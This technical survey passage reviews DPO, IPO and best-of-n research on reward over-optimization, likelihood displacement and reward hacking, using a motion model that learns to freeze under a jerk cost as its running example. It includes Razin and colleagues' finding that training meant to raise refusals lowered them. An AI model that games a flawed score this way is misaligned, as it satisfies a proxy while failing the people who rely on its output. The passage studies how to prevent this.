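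Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can teach the model the opposite of what was intended. They trained three language models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token, the unit of text a model produces in one step. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

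| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of the preferred answer | Other answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |

The drop in the top row is harmless because the new answers mean the same thing. In the other rows, much of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning.

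Their explanation is geometric. A language model chooses its next token by comparing an internal vector with a stored vector for each token. Training with DPO on one pair moves the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's stored vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, to simplify, that the stored vectors lie on a line, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +1, which points toward "Yes".

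Suppose the model starts at 90% "No", 5% "Never" and 5% "Yes". Two units of movement multiply these probabilities by $e^{-2}$, $e^{-4}$ and $e^{2}$, and the model then rescales them to sum to 1. It now answers "Yes" 75% of the time and "No" 25%. The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 18 to 133, so training has gone well by DPO's measure.

The same geometry can cause a model trained to prefer lower jerk to produce a frozen figure. Suppose that a motion model can learn only to multiply the probability of each motion by $e^{-ks}$, where $s$ is its speed, and that it trains on a walk at speed 0.9 that beat a walk at speed 1.1. Each increase in $k$ favors the slower walk over the faster one, and a frozen figure over both. If the frozen figure started out a million times less likely than the slower walk, it becomes equally likely once the slower walk's odds over the faster one have grown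 about 22-fold. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO gradient at that point is still 85% of its initial strength. The bound on what best-of-n can select doesn't prevent this, because the frozen figure becomes more likely even though the training data contain nothing slower than 0.9.

Real networks can learn much more than a preference for low speed, so this example is a worst case. But Razin and colleagues found a serious failure in a realistic setting, with pairs drawn from the model's own samples. They tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliant responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and a reward model broke the tie.

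DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests held out from training. Training did the opposite of what the ranking favored, even though the responses were sampled from the starting model and ranked sensibly.

Pairs of similar responses caused most of the harm. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score built from the vectors $\mathbf h$ that the model computes at each token:

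$$\Big\langle \sum_k \mathbf h_k^{+},\ \sum_k \mathbf h_k^{-}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\sum_k \mathbf h_k^{+}\Big\rVert^2,$$

where $+$ marks the preferred response and $-$ the rejected one. A higher value predicts a larger loss of probability for the preferred response. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest values, after an adjustment for length, prevented the fall in refusals. So did adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses, though it raised the refusal rate less.

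Ranking a model's own samples tends to produce similar pairs, because both samples come from the same model and the same prompt. Pairing the best sample with the worst should make the pairs less similar, but two ordinary walks may still be very alike.

### How far β can fall

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimization would appear in their method, and wondered whether a slight drop in performance late in training was a case of it. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) report a much larger drop. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs, with seven values of $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.002, and averaged its results on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and general knowledge. Standard DPO did best with $\beta$ at about 0.02. It did much worse at 0.01, and at 0.002 the model had lost almost all of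 its ability.

A low $\beta$ is aggressive because DPO keeps pushing on each pair for longer. At $\beta=0.2$ the push falls to 0.1 once the log odds have grown by 11, while at $\beta=0.002$ they must grow by about 1,100. A smaller $\beta$ also shrinks the gradient, but the researchers used AdamW, an optimizer that largely cancels changes in the gradient's overall size, so in effect the model kept changing at full speed for the whole run.

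GAW-PO, their own method, reduces the penalty on tokens in the rejected response that also support preferred responses. It identifies these tokens by comparing the weight changes that each token would cause and finding where they agree. The method kept improving as $\beta$ fell, and did best at 0.002. Two control runs at $\beta = 0.002$ show where the benefit comes from.

| Weights on the rejected tokens, at $\beta=0.002$ | Average over 11 tests |
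|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 |
| No preference training | 39.86 |

Roughly halving the push against every rejected token prevented the collapse, and the model finished almost six points above its starting point. The collapse at low $\beta$ therefore comes mainly from pushing rejected outputs down too hard, as expected if displaced probability is the cause.

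The safe range in this experiment may be narrower than usual. The sweep used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, five times the rate the researchers chose for DPO in their main comparison, and the pairs came from a published dataset instead of the model's own samples. Zhang and Ranganath also found, with a smaller model and different data, that DPO fell short of its predicted win rate at low $\beta$, so the pattern is not unique to Olmo.

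The same $\beta$ also applies to every prompt. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, if a starting model is ideal on some prompts and poor on others, a loss of the DPO or IPO type can't improve it on the second group without making it worse on the first. When the trained model equals the starting model, the logarithms in these losses are zero regardless of the data, and moving away from the starting model almost always lowers the loss. A motion generator whose output is already smoother than human motion would get the same push toward smoothness as a jerky one.

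Their alternative, EXPO, drops the implied score and adds an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, designed to preserve its behavior on prompts it already handles well. In a controlled test with known preferences, DPO-type losses produced degenerate models, while EXPO did not. EXPO also had higher win rates on real data.

Staying close to the starting model is not always enough. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) constructed a choice among three options in which the best possible model is within a bounded KL divergence of the starting model. If a poor option appears in only one comparison and happens to win it, DPO and IPO can both lose more than 0.15 of true quality on a scale from 0 to 1. This happens with probability at least 9.8%, however large the dataset. It can't happen in this way with jerk, because a program makes no chance errors when it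 compares costs. But a flaw in the cost produces wrong labels that all err in the same direction, so more data won't average them out.

In theory, the weakness comes from limited data coverage. According to Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, DPO's guarantees require data that cover the outputs of every model that training might reach. Their method, PEPO, trains several models on separate parts of the data and favors outputs they agree on. In a simplified setting without neural networks, its guarantee requires coverage of only one good model's outputs.

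### Whether fresh samples correct the drift

Defenders of ranking can reply that these failures come from stale pairs. In the refusal experiment, the models generated their samples only once, before training began, when most pairs contained two refusals, so the comparisons could not reflect how common harmful responses later became. If the developer samples and ranks again after each round of training, the drift shows up in the next samples and the ranking can correct it.

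This works well in the "Yes" and "No" example. After the drift, two fresh answers include one "Yes" and one "No" 37% of the time. If the judge prefers "No", training on those pairs pushes the model back toward "No". The extra term that Su and colleagues found also vanishes when the pairs come from the current model.

Fresh samples don't fix the DPO loss. Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower loss can accompany a lower win rate even if every pair comes from the current model. They therefore advise developers to use measured win rates to decide when to stop training. Fresh samples also don't restore $\beta$'s role, because a program still labels every new pair with complete consistency.

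The reply works only if the ranking puts the new outputs near the bottom. A judge that scores harmful responses low will do this. But a jerk cost ranks a frozen figure first, because a figure that doesn't move has no jerk. Once frozen figures become common among the samples, resampling lets the ranking reward the exploit for the first time.

### Predictions that only this view makes

If ranking is just a smaller dose of the same optimization, a ranked model and a directly optimized model should produce degenerate outputs about equally often when they have the same KL divergence from the starting model. The limited-reach explanation predicts fewer degenerate outputs from best-of-n, because two models at the same divergence can differ enormously in how likely they are to produce one rare output. The explanation that ranking hides the size of scores also predicts an advantage for ranking, at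 least where an exploit scores far higher than other outputs.

The dose view also predicts that ranking will end in the same failures as direct minimization if training continues long enough. Limited reach implies instead that a rare flaw will stay rare as long as the developer selects from the starting model's samples. Under the dose view, direct minimization should also become as safe as ranking if a developer shortens the run or lowers the learning rate.

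Both predictions hold exactly for the motion model that can only reweight by speed. DPO, REINFORCE and gradient descent can only raise $k$, so two models at the same distance from the start are identical. A large network can move in many directions, and two methods may move it equally far along different ones. Displacement is probably an example. A large dose of DPO can also fail differently from direct minimization. At $\beta=0.002$ the Olmo model lost its ability to do mathematics and write code, whereas direct minimization would be expected to make it unusually good at satisfying a flawed score.

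## Does ranking do better at the same distance from the starting model?

If ranking does better only because it applies less of the same optimization, its advantage should vanish when the ranked and directly optimized models are equally far from the starting model. Testing this requires measuring true quality at many distances. Human ratings on that scale are very expensive, so researchers usually use a large model's ratings instead.

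### A large model in place of human judgment

Later studies followed the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. For each pair of answers from a language model, they always labeled the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, and optimized a language model against each of these smaller reward models.

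Researchers call the large model the gold model and its score the gold reward. The gold reward represents the true aim, and the small model's score is the flawed measure that a developer can use, as jerk is for motion. Researchers can compute both scores for any output, so they can plot gold reward against KL divergence and see where the gold reward stops rising.

Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that uses their size. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. With both methods the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model has a gold reward of 0, the fitted curves are

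$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the rise and $\beta$ the later decline, and each method has its own values. This $\beta$, which is not the strength of a KL penalty, shrinks as the small reward model gets larger. The formulas also determine where each curve peaks and where the gain is entirely lost.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
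|---|---|---|
| Peak, in $d$ | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gain gone, in $d$ | 2 times the peak | 2.7 times the peak |
| Gain gone, in KL divergence | 4 times the peak | 7.4 times the peak |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with at most 1,000 samples, a distance of about 6 nats from the starting model. The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

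Optimizing too far takes much more computation with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning. Suppose the gain from best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The gain falls to zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples. In the reinforcement learning runs, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew in proportion to the steps. A run that lasts 2.7 times as long as it took to reach the peak therefore loses the whole gain. Best-of-n is safer in practice partly because few developers could generate enough samples to optimize too far.

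The gold reward can decline only if errors in the score become more harmful among high-scoring outputs. Random error isn't enough. If the error is normally distributed, independent of quality, and has the same variance as quality, then half of every gain in the score is real and the gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs that differ from the small model's training data.

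### Why equal distances can mislead

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. At the same distance from the starting model, best-of-n therefore has a higher gold reward while both curves are rising, but it can have a lower one after its own peak. This contradicts the dose view's prediction that the two methods do equal damage at equal distances, but it doesn't consistently favor ranking either.

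Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. Changes unrelated to the reward, such as switching to equally good wording, can increase the divergence without affecting either score. A very small, well-targeted change can also alter behavior greatly while adding little divergence.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when compared at equal values of the small model's score. Reinforcement learning had a lower gold reward at first but later reached a higher peak than best-of-n. If ranking gave general protection against a flawed score, best-of-n should have had the higher peak.

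Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

It also helps to know how much any method could gain at a given distance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for the case where true quality is normally distributed over the starting model's outputs, with standard deviation $\sigma$. At a KL divergence of $K$, every positive number $t$ gives a bound on the gain in average quality:

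$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-16 is 1.8 nats from the starting model, so no method at that distance can gain more than $1.92\sigma$. With a perfect score, best-of-16 gains $1.77\sigma$, or 92% of the limit. So when the score is accurate, ranking gains nearly as much as any method can at such a short distance, and other methods can do much better only if they handle errors in the score better.

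A learned score has a second limit, which depends on the number $M$ of comparisons used to train it. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, this limit grows only with $\sqrt{\log M}$. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, small reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest reward model, the curve $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, and a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The data hardly distinguish the two curves, but both show quickly diminishing returns from more comparisons.

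The same curve fitted a simulation of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, in which Aouad and colleagues reweighted samples from the starting model by the exponential of their scores. This supports the idea that the two methods have similar ideal solutions. It is weak evidence about real reinforcement learning, because they didn't train a language model with either method.

### The same rise and fall in DPO

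In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO also over-optimizes. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss becomes zero once the better output leads by a fixed margin. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven values of $\beta$, which here controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. They used GPT-4 as the gold model, measuring how often it preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

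With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Most runs with weak restraint did best after only a quarter of the training data, and then their win rate fell while the divergence kept growing. Even a single pass over the data could therefore be too much training.

The smallest model moved furthest from the starting model and began to get worse almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to over-optimization, and with IPO it showed little or none. IPO ended at lower divergences than DPO for the same $\beta$. This fits the earlier argument that the DPO loss keeps changing the model past the point where the IPO loss would have reached its minimum.

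The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, though a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well. So performance can rise and then fall in the same way when a method learns only from the order as when it uses the size of the score.

Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the problem to outputs that no pair contains. Suppose a dataset compares the same two answers twice, and each wins once. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever the two answers are equally likely, even if both have almost no probability and the rest goes to a third answer that nobody compared. A program that ranks answers wouldn't produce such contradictory comparisons. But when the researchers trained a small network on a single consistent comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all still moved substantial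 probability to sequences outside the data.

The models also learned shortcuts. Length alone explained much of the variation in how strongly training had favored a summary, especially for the smallest model. The effect was also stronger when training kept the model close to its starting point. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity or freedom to change relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred samples from rejected ones. For a motion model trained on jerk, that feature would probably be speed.

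All of these runs used fixed pairs, so they show that an order-based loss does not by itself protect a model. They don't test what happens when a developer keeps ranking new samples from the current model.

### How many samples are too many

For best-of-n, the peak of the curve is the hacking threshold. Let $q(u)$ be the average true quality of outputs at position $u$ in the starting model's ranking. The average true quality of the winner is

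$$Q(n)=\int_0^1 q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du,$$

and its slope in $n$ is zero when

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The factor $1+n\log u$ is positive only when $u$ is above $e^{-1/n}$. With 16 samples, for example, adding another makes outputs above the 94th percentile more likely and the rest less likely. At the threshold, the effects of these two changes on true quality cancel out.

Where this happens depends largely on how rare the flaw is. Suppose an ordinary output's true quality equals its position in the ranking, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), while flawed outputs rank first but have a quality of 0. If flawed outputs make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the starting model's samples, the top-ranked of $n$ samples has an average quality of $\frac{n}{n+1}(1-\varepsilon)^{n+1}$, which peaks near $n=1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

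| Samples ranked | Flaw in 1 of 100 | Flaw in 1 of 10,000 | Flaw in 1 of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Threshold | about 10 | about 100 | about 1,000 |

The threshold for a one-in-a-million flaw is about 1,000 samples, because by then drawing more samples barely improves the best ordinary one. The loss just beyond the threshold is small, however, and even 10,000 samples give an average quality of 0.99.

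*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states a theorem that $Q(n)$ has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, so true quality can keep rising, keep falling, or change direction once. This is too general, because quality rose, fell and rose again in the earlier example with errors of equal size. $Q(n)$ is guaranteed to have a single peak when quality rises along the ranking and then falls near the top, as it does with a rare flaw.

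HedgeTune, the paper's method for finding the threshold, starts with outputs that have both a score and a measurement of true quality. It converts the scores to positions in the ranking and solves the equation above numerically. A developer could measure quality once with a strong judge that is too expensive to run on every output, then rank with the cheaper score.

In one test, the researchers made the score agree with the truth except on the top 5% of answers, where they reversed the relationship. With about 50 or more samples, a tuned version of the softened selection that Aminian and colleagues studied gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs. When hacking occurred, tuning either $n$ or the softened selection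 avoided the decline in true reward. When a score conflicted with the truth throughout, not selecting at all worked best.

HedgeTune works poorly for very rare flaws. If a developer has people rate 10,000 motions, a one-in-a-million frozen figure has only a 1% chance of being among them. If it isn't, quality appears to rise with every additional sample, and HedgeTune finds no threshold. The missing threshold matters little for a developer who ranks 16 samples, but it could mislead one who plans to rank 100,000.

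Noisy labels can lower the threshold to ordinary sample sizes. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Best-of-n made the answers worse beyond 16 samples.

Ichihara and colleagues study a remedy that subtracts a penalty from each sample's score. In one version, the penalty is the sample's average distance in meaning from the other samples, so an unusual output needs a much higher score to win. This penalty could stop a frozen figure from beating 15 walks, because the figure would look unlike all of them. The penalty would do little against a slightly slow walk, which looks like the rest.

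### What changes when quality is a win rate

The guarantee that Sriraman and Block prove for best-of-n concerns its win rate against the starting model. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the fraction of ordinary pairs that the score misorders. Up to constants, best-of-n falls short of the win rate of a better model $\pi^*$ by at most

$$(M+n)\,\varepsilon+\mathcal E_M+e^{-n/M},\qquad \mathcal E_M=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\max\!\left(0,\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-M\right)\right].$$

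This holds for any positive $M$. The term containing $n\varepsilon$ is the damage from reward hacking, which follows from the $n$-fold bound. The term $\mathcal E_M$ is the share of $\pi^*$ that can't be matched if no output may become more than $M$ times as likely as under the starting model. The last term accounts for the risk that none of the $n$ samples is good enough.

Suppose $\pi^*$ produces only the best twentieth of the starting model's outputs, and the score misorders one pair in a thousand. With $M=20$, $\mathcal E_M$ is zero. Ignoring constants, the bound is lowest near 80 samples, at about 0.12. At 1,000 samples it is above 1, so it no longer provides a guarantee.

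Sriraman and Block also prove that every method based on samples and scores has cases where it falls short by roughly the smallest value of $M\varepsilon+\mathcal E_M$, which is 0.02 in this example. Best-of-n with a tuned $n$ comes within a logarithmic factor of that limit. This result compares ranking only with other ways of choosing among samples, not with methods that train the model.

They propose a small change for developers who want to draw more samples without more hacking. The developer draws $n$ samples, keeps the best $n/M$, and picks one of those at random. This is Taylor's quantilizer with $q=1/M$, applied to a model's own samples. Its bound is $M\varepsilon+\mathcal E_M+1/n$, again up to constants, so more samples can only lower the bound.

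With $M=20$, this method returns a one-in-a-million frozen figure at most 20 times in a million, however many samples the developer draws. But its picks tend to score lower than those of best-of-n. A random pick from the top twentieth outscores a fresh sample 97.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the best of 1,000. The developer must also choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common.

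### Fresh samples against fixed pairs

None of these comparisons separates the effect of ranking from the effect of using on-policy samples. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separated them by using the IPO loss in both of its methods. The offline method trained on a fixed set of pairs, while the online method had a preference model rank two new answers from the current model at each step. Both methods learned only from which answer ranked higher, so any difference between them had to come from the source of the answers and their labels.

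The gold model had 11 billion parameters, and the models being trained had 770 million. The offline method had two advantages. It trained on labels from the gold model itself, whereas the online method used a weaker preference model trained on those labels. The researchers also tried many settings for the offline method but only one for the online method.

The online method still generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence on the four datasets, which covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Its peak win rate was higher on all four. The gap was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. Both methods' win rates fell after their peaks, so fresh samples allowed a model to improve further but didn't prevent over-optimization.

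To find the cause, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new model on them offline. This model saw the same answers and labels, yet on three of the datasets it did little better than the ordinary offline method. It came close to the online result only in general chat. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, so the pairs need to match the current model only approximately.

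Training offline on better answers did not close the gap either. The researchers generated new pairs with the final online model, whose answers had a very high win rate, and had the gold model label them. A model trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly over the starting model. Pairs that resembled the starting model's own outputs worked better. This favors ranking a model's own samples even when the developer samples only once.

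The offline models became better at telling winning answers from losing ones, picking the gold model's choice in 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs, while the online models did no better than chance. But among the offline models, this accuracy had almost no relation to the quality of the answers they wrote. A developer therefore can't use accuracy on the training pairs to judge whether DPO or IPO is improving the outputs.

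*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) offers the explanation that offline methods constrain the model to stay close to the starting model only on outputs in the fixed data, so little constrains it when it produces other outputs.

### Why on-policy training tends to stay close

On-policy training also tends to move a model less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on fixed answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested how much of its earlier ability it had kept. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. It improved the new skill with almost no loss of other abilities, whereas fine-tuning reached similar results only by damaging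 them.

The KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well. It was averaged over the starting model's outputs, the reverse of the usual direction. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, regardless of the training method, and 71% in the language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues then compared four methods on the science questions to find out what kept the model close.

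| Method | Source of the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Small |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct answers | Current model | No | Small |
| Fine-tuning on fixed answers | Outside the model | No | Large |
| SimPO | Outside the model | Yes | Large |

Like DPO, SimPO learns from the order of two answers, but its loss doesn't use the starting model as a reference. Trained on outside answers, it drifted about as far from the starting model as ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers did. GRPO, which learns from scores on the model's own samples, stayed close. In this experiment, the on-policy samples kept the model near its starting point.

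The theory behind this result is simple when answers are either right or wrong. If a developer samples from the starting model and keeps only the correct answers, the resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model of any distribution that is always correct. That divergence is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the starting model's success rate, so a model that is right half the time has to move only 0.69 nats to be always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-correct model closest to the starting model.

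Whether this helps against degenerate solutions depends on how many outputs can get a perfect score. With plain jerk as the cost, only a motionless figure scores perfectly, so the closest model to the starting one that always scores perfectly produces only motionless figures. If the cost counts every motion below a certain jerk as perfect, similar to the threshold in PARC, that closest model keeps all ordinary motions below the limit in their original proportions.

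Training can also stay close to the starting model without on-policy sampling. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated which correct labels required the smallest move from the starting model and fine-tuned a network on them. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a network on the outputs of one already trained by reinforcement learning worked as well as reinforcement learning itself. The distribution a model learns therefore matters more than the algorithm used to train it.

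### What a gold model can't measure

The gold model is also a reward model with flaws. Gao and colleagues point out that their design misses any difference between the labels and what people want. They also note that reward models may resemble one another. If the gold model and the small model both score long answers too highly, gold reward will keep rising as the answers become too long, and the plot will show no reward hacking. Using GPT-4 as the judge could hide the same problem in the DPO experiments.

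The scores in these experiments are also learned, so they become less accurate away from their training data. Tang and colleagues' preference model agreed with the gold model less often as the online model drifted. This is why error tends to grow with KL divergence, and why more comparisons move the peak further out.

A formula for jerk has no such link to distance, and more comparisons cannot improve it. A slightly slow walk can be worse than a normal one even at a very small divergence. The fitted curves and the positions of their peaks may therefore not apply to such a cost.

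These plots also show averages, which reveal little about rare failures. If the starting model freezes once in a million samples, best-of-16 would return 0.03 frozen figures on average in a test with 2,048 prompts, the number Tang and colleagues used. A method that froze 100 times as often would return about three, which would hardly change the average. An experiment of this size could therefore easily miss the protection that the $n$-fold bound describes.

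## Motion, robotics and driving: does ranking hold without an anchor?

In motion, robotics and driving, the cost often comes from a physics simulator, which can detect whether a foot slides, an object topples or a car leaves the road. Few simulators can also provide a useful gradient, so researchers in these fields often choose ranking because it doesn't need one, whether or not it resists hacking.

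None of five recent studies of preference training in motion, robotics and driving made the most informative comparison, which is to train the same model on the same cost both by direct minimization and by ranking. Some include no direct method, and the others changed the cost, the data or the starting model along with the method. However, two of the studies varied the strength of the anchor term, and two others trained without one.

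### Ranking motions by what a simulated body can do

PhysMoDPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, ranks motions after a simulated body has attempted them. A controller called DeepMimic tries to make the body follow each of the 12 samples for a prompt. If $X$ is the generated motion and $\mathcal T(X)$ is what the simulated body does, the tracking error is

$$\Delta(X)=\lVert \mathcal T(X)-X\rVert^2.$$

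A large error means that the controller had to change the motion a great deal to obey physics.

This error is used alongside the foot-sliding and text scores, and models that accept target positions for some joints are also scored on their distance from those targets. The winner of a pair must be better on every score. Training uses the original motions of each pair, so the model learns to produce motions that need little correction.

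The text score prevents a frozen figure from ranking above a decent walk. But under this rule, a frozen figure can't rank below any other motion either, because none can have less sliding. The pairs therefore neither reward freezing nor teach the model to avoid it.

The rule also discards many comparisons. If the three scores for a text prompt were independent, one of two motions would win on all three a quarter of the time, so 12 samples would still give about 16 usable pairs out of 66. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they ranked by a weighted sum instead, which they attribute to sensitivity to the choice of weights and to reward hacking.

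They tested repeated rounds on OmniControl, a motion model that accepts target positions. In the table, FID compares the generated motions with recorded ones, and lower is better in every column.

| Model | Control error | Distance from text | FID | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1998 | 4.24 | 5.82 | 115.12 |
| After round 1 | 0.1421 | 3.36 | 1.17 | 72.13 |
| After round 2 | 0.1324 | 3.34 | 0.97 | 63.55 |
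| After round 3 | 0.1298 | 3.33 | 0.93 | 62.31 |
| Recorded human motion | 0.0536 | 3.15 | 0.98 | 62.96 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Jerk fell to just below the level of human motion in the same simulator, although it was not one of the scores. The paper reports no fourth round, so we don't know whether jerk would have kept falling.

Zhang and colleagues report that ranking by tracking error alone favored overly conservative motions and made training diverge faster. We would expect this, since motions with very little movement are the easiest to track. The damage after one round was mild, with an FID of 1.61 and jerk of 74.76. Adding the control and sliding scores lowered jerk to 68.43. Adding text agreement then raised it to 72.13, which the researchers attribute to more dynamic movement. All of these runs kept the anchor term, so they don't show what ranking by tracking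 error alone would do without it.

The gains also appeared on a simulated H1 robot with a different controller. Control error fell from 0.5121 to 0.2497 and jerk from 279 to 173, so the gains did not come only from exploiting quirks of DeepMimic. However, the starting model had trained with one target joint at a time, while the test used several. After the researchers retrained it with several joints, PhysMoDPO lowered control error only from 0.0938 to 0.0923. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from correcting this mismatch.

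Zhang and colleagues did not minimize their scores directly, so their study doesn't compare ranking with direct minimization of the same cost. They note that ReinDiffuse, another motion system, uses reinforcement learning to train on penalties for floating and sliding, but they didn't apply that method to their own scores. They credit their results to the simulator's feedback and the repeated rounds, but their own tests suggest that the anchor mattered at least as much.

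### How strong the anchor has to be

PhysMoDPO's full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the better motion of each pair and $\lambda$ is the anchor weight. The reason for the second term is easier to see when DPO is written out for diffusion models.

In the adapted loss, a low squared error at removing noise takes the place of a high probability. Let $d_w$ be the trained model's error on the better motion minus the starting model's error, and let $d_l$ be the same difference for the worse motion. With constant factors absorbed into $\beta$, the loss is

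$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(d_l-d_w)\big).$$

As with language models, the model can drift, getting worse at both motions while the loss falls.

The anchor adds $\lambda d_w$, apart from a constant. Suppose that a change of size $s$ raises the two errors by $s$ and $rs$, with $r>1$. At the start, the slope of the total loss is

$$\lambda-\frac{\beta\,(r-1)}{2},$$

so this drift lowers the loss only if $\beta/\lambda$ is above $2/(r-1)$. As the drift continues, the DPO term flattens while the anchor keeps the same slope. In this example, any positive $\lambda$ eventually stops the drift, but with $\lambda=0$ it never stops.

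Whether the drift starts therefore depends on the ratio $\beta/\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues varied $\beta$ and $\lambda$ separately, but sorting their runs by this ratio shows a clear pattern.

| $\beta/\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $\lambda$ | Control error | FID | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (anchor only) | – | – | 0.1536 | 2.63 | 92.56 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.1513 | 2.42 | 91.31 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 0.1476 | 2.29 | 88.07 |
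| 2.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.1458 | 1.95 | 85.83 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 0.1440 | 1.82 | 81.11 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 0.1421 | 1.17 | 72.13 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.1771 | 4.31 | 103.64 |
| 25 | 50 | 2 | 0.1848 | 4.41 | 106.02 |
| No anchor | 20 | 0 | 0.2348 | 5.28 | 116.77 |

All three measures improve steadily up to a ratio of 10 and are much worse at 20. A threshold like the one in the example would explain the jump. The first row comes from a separate comparison and may include more rounds of training, but it fits the same order.

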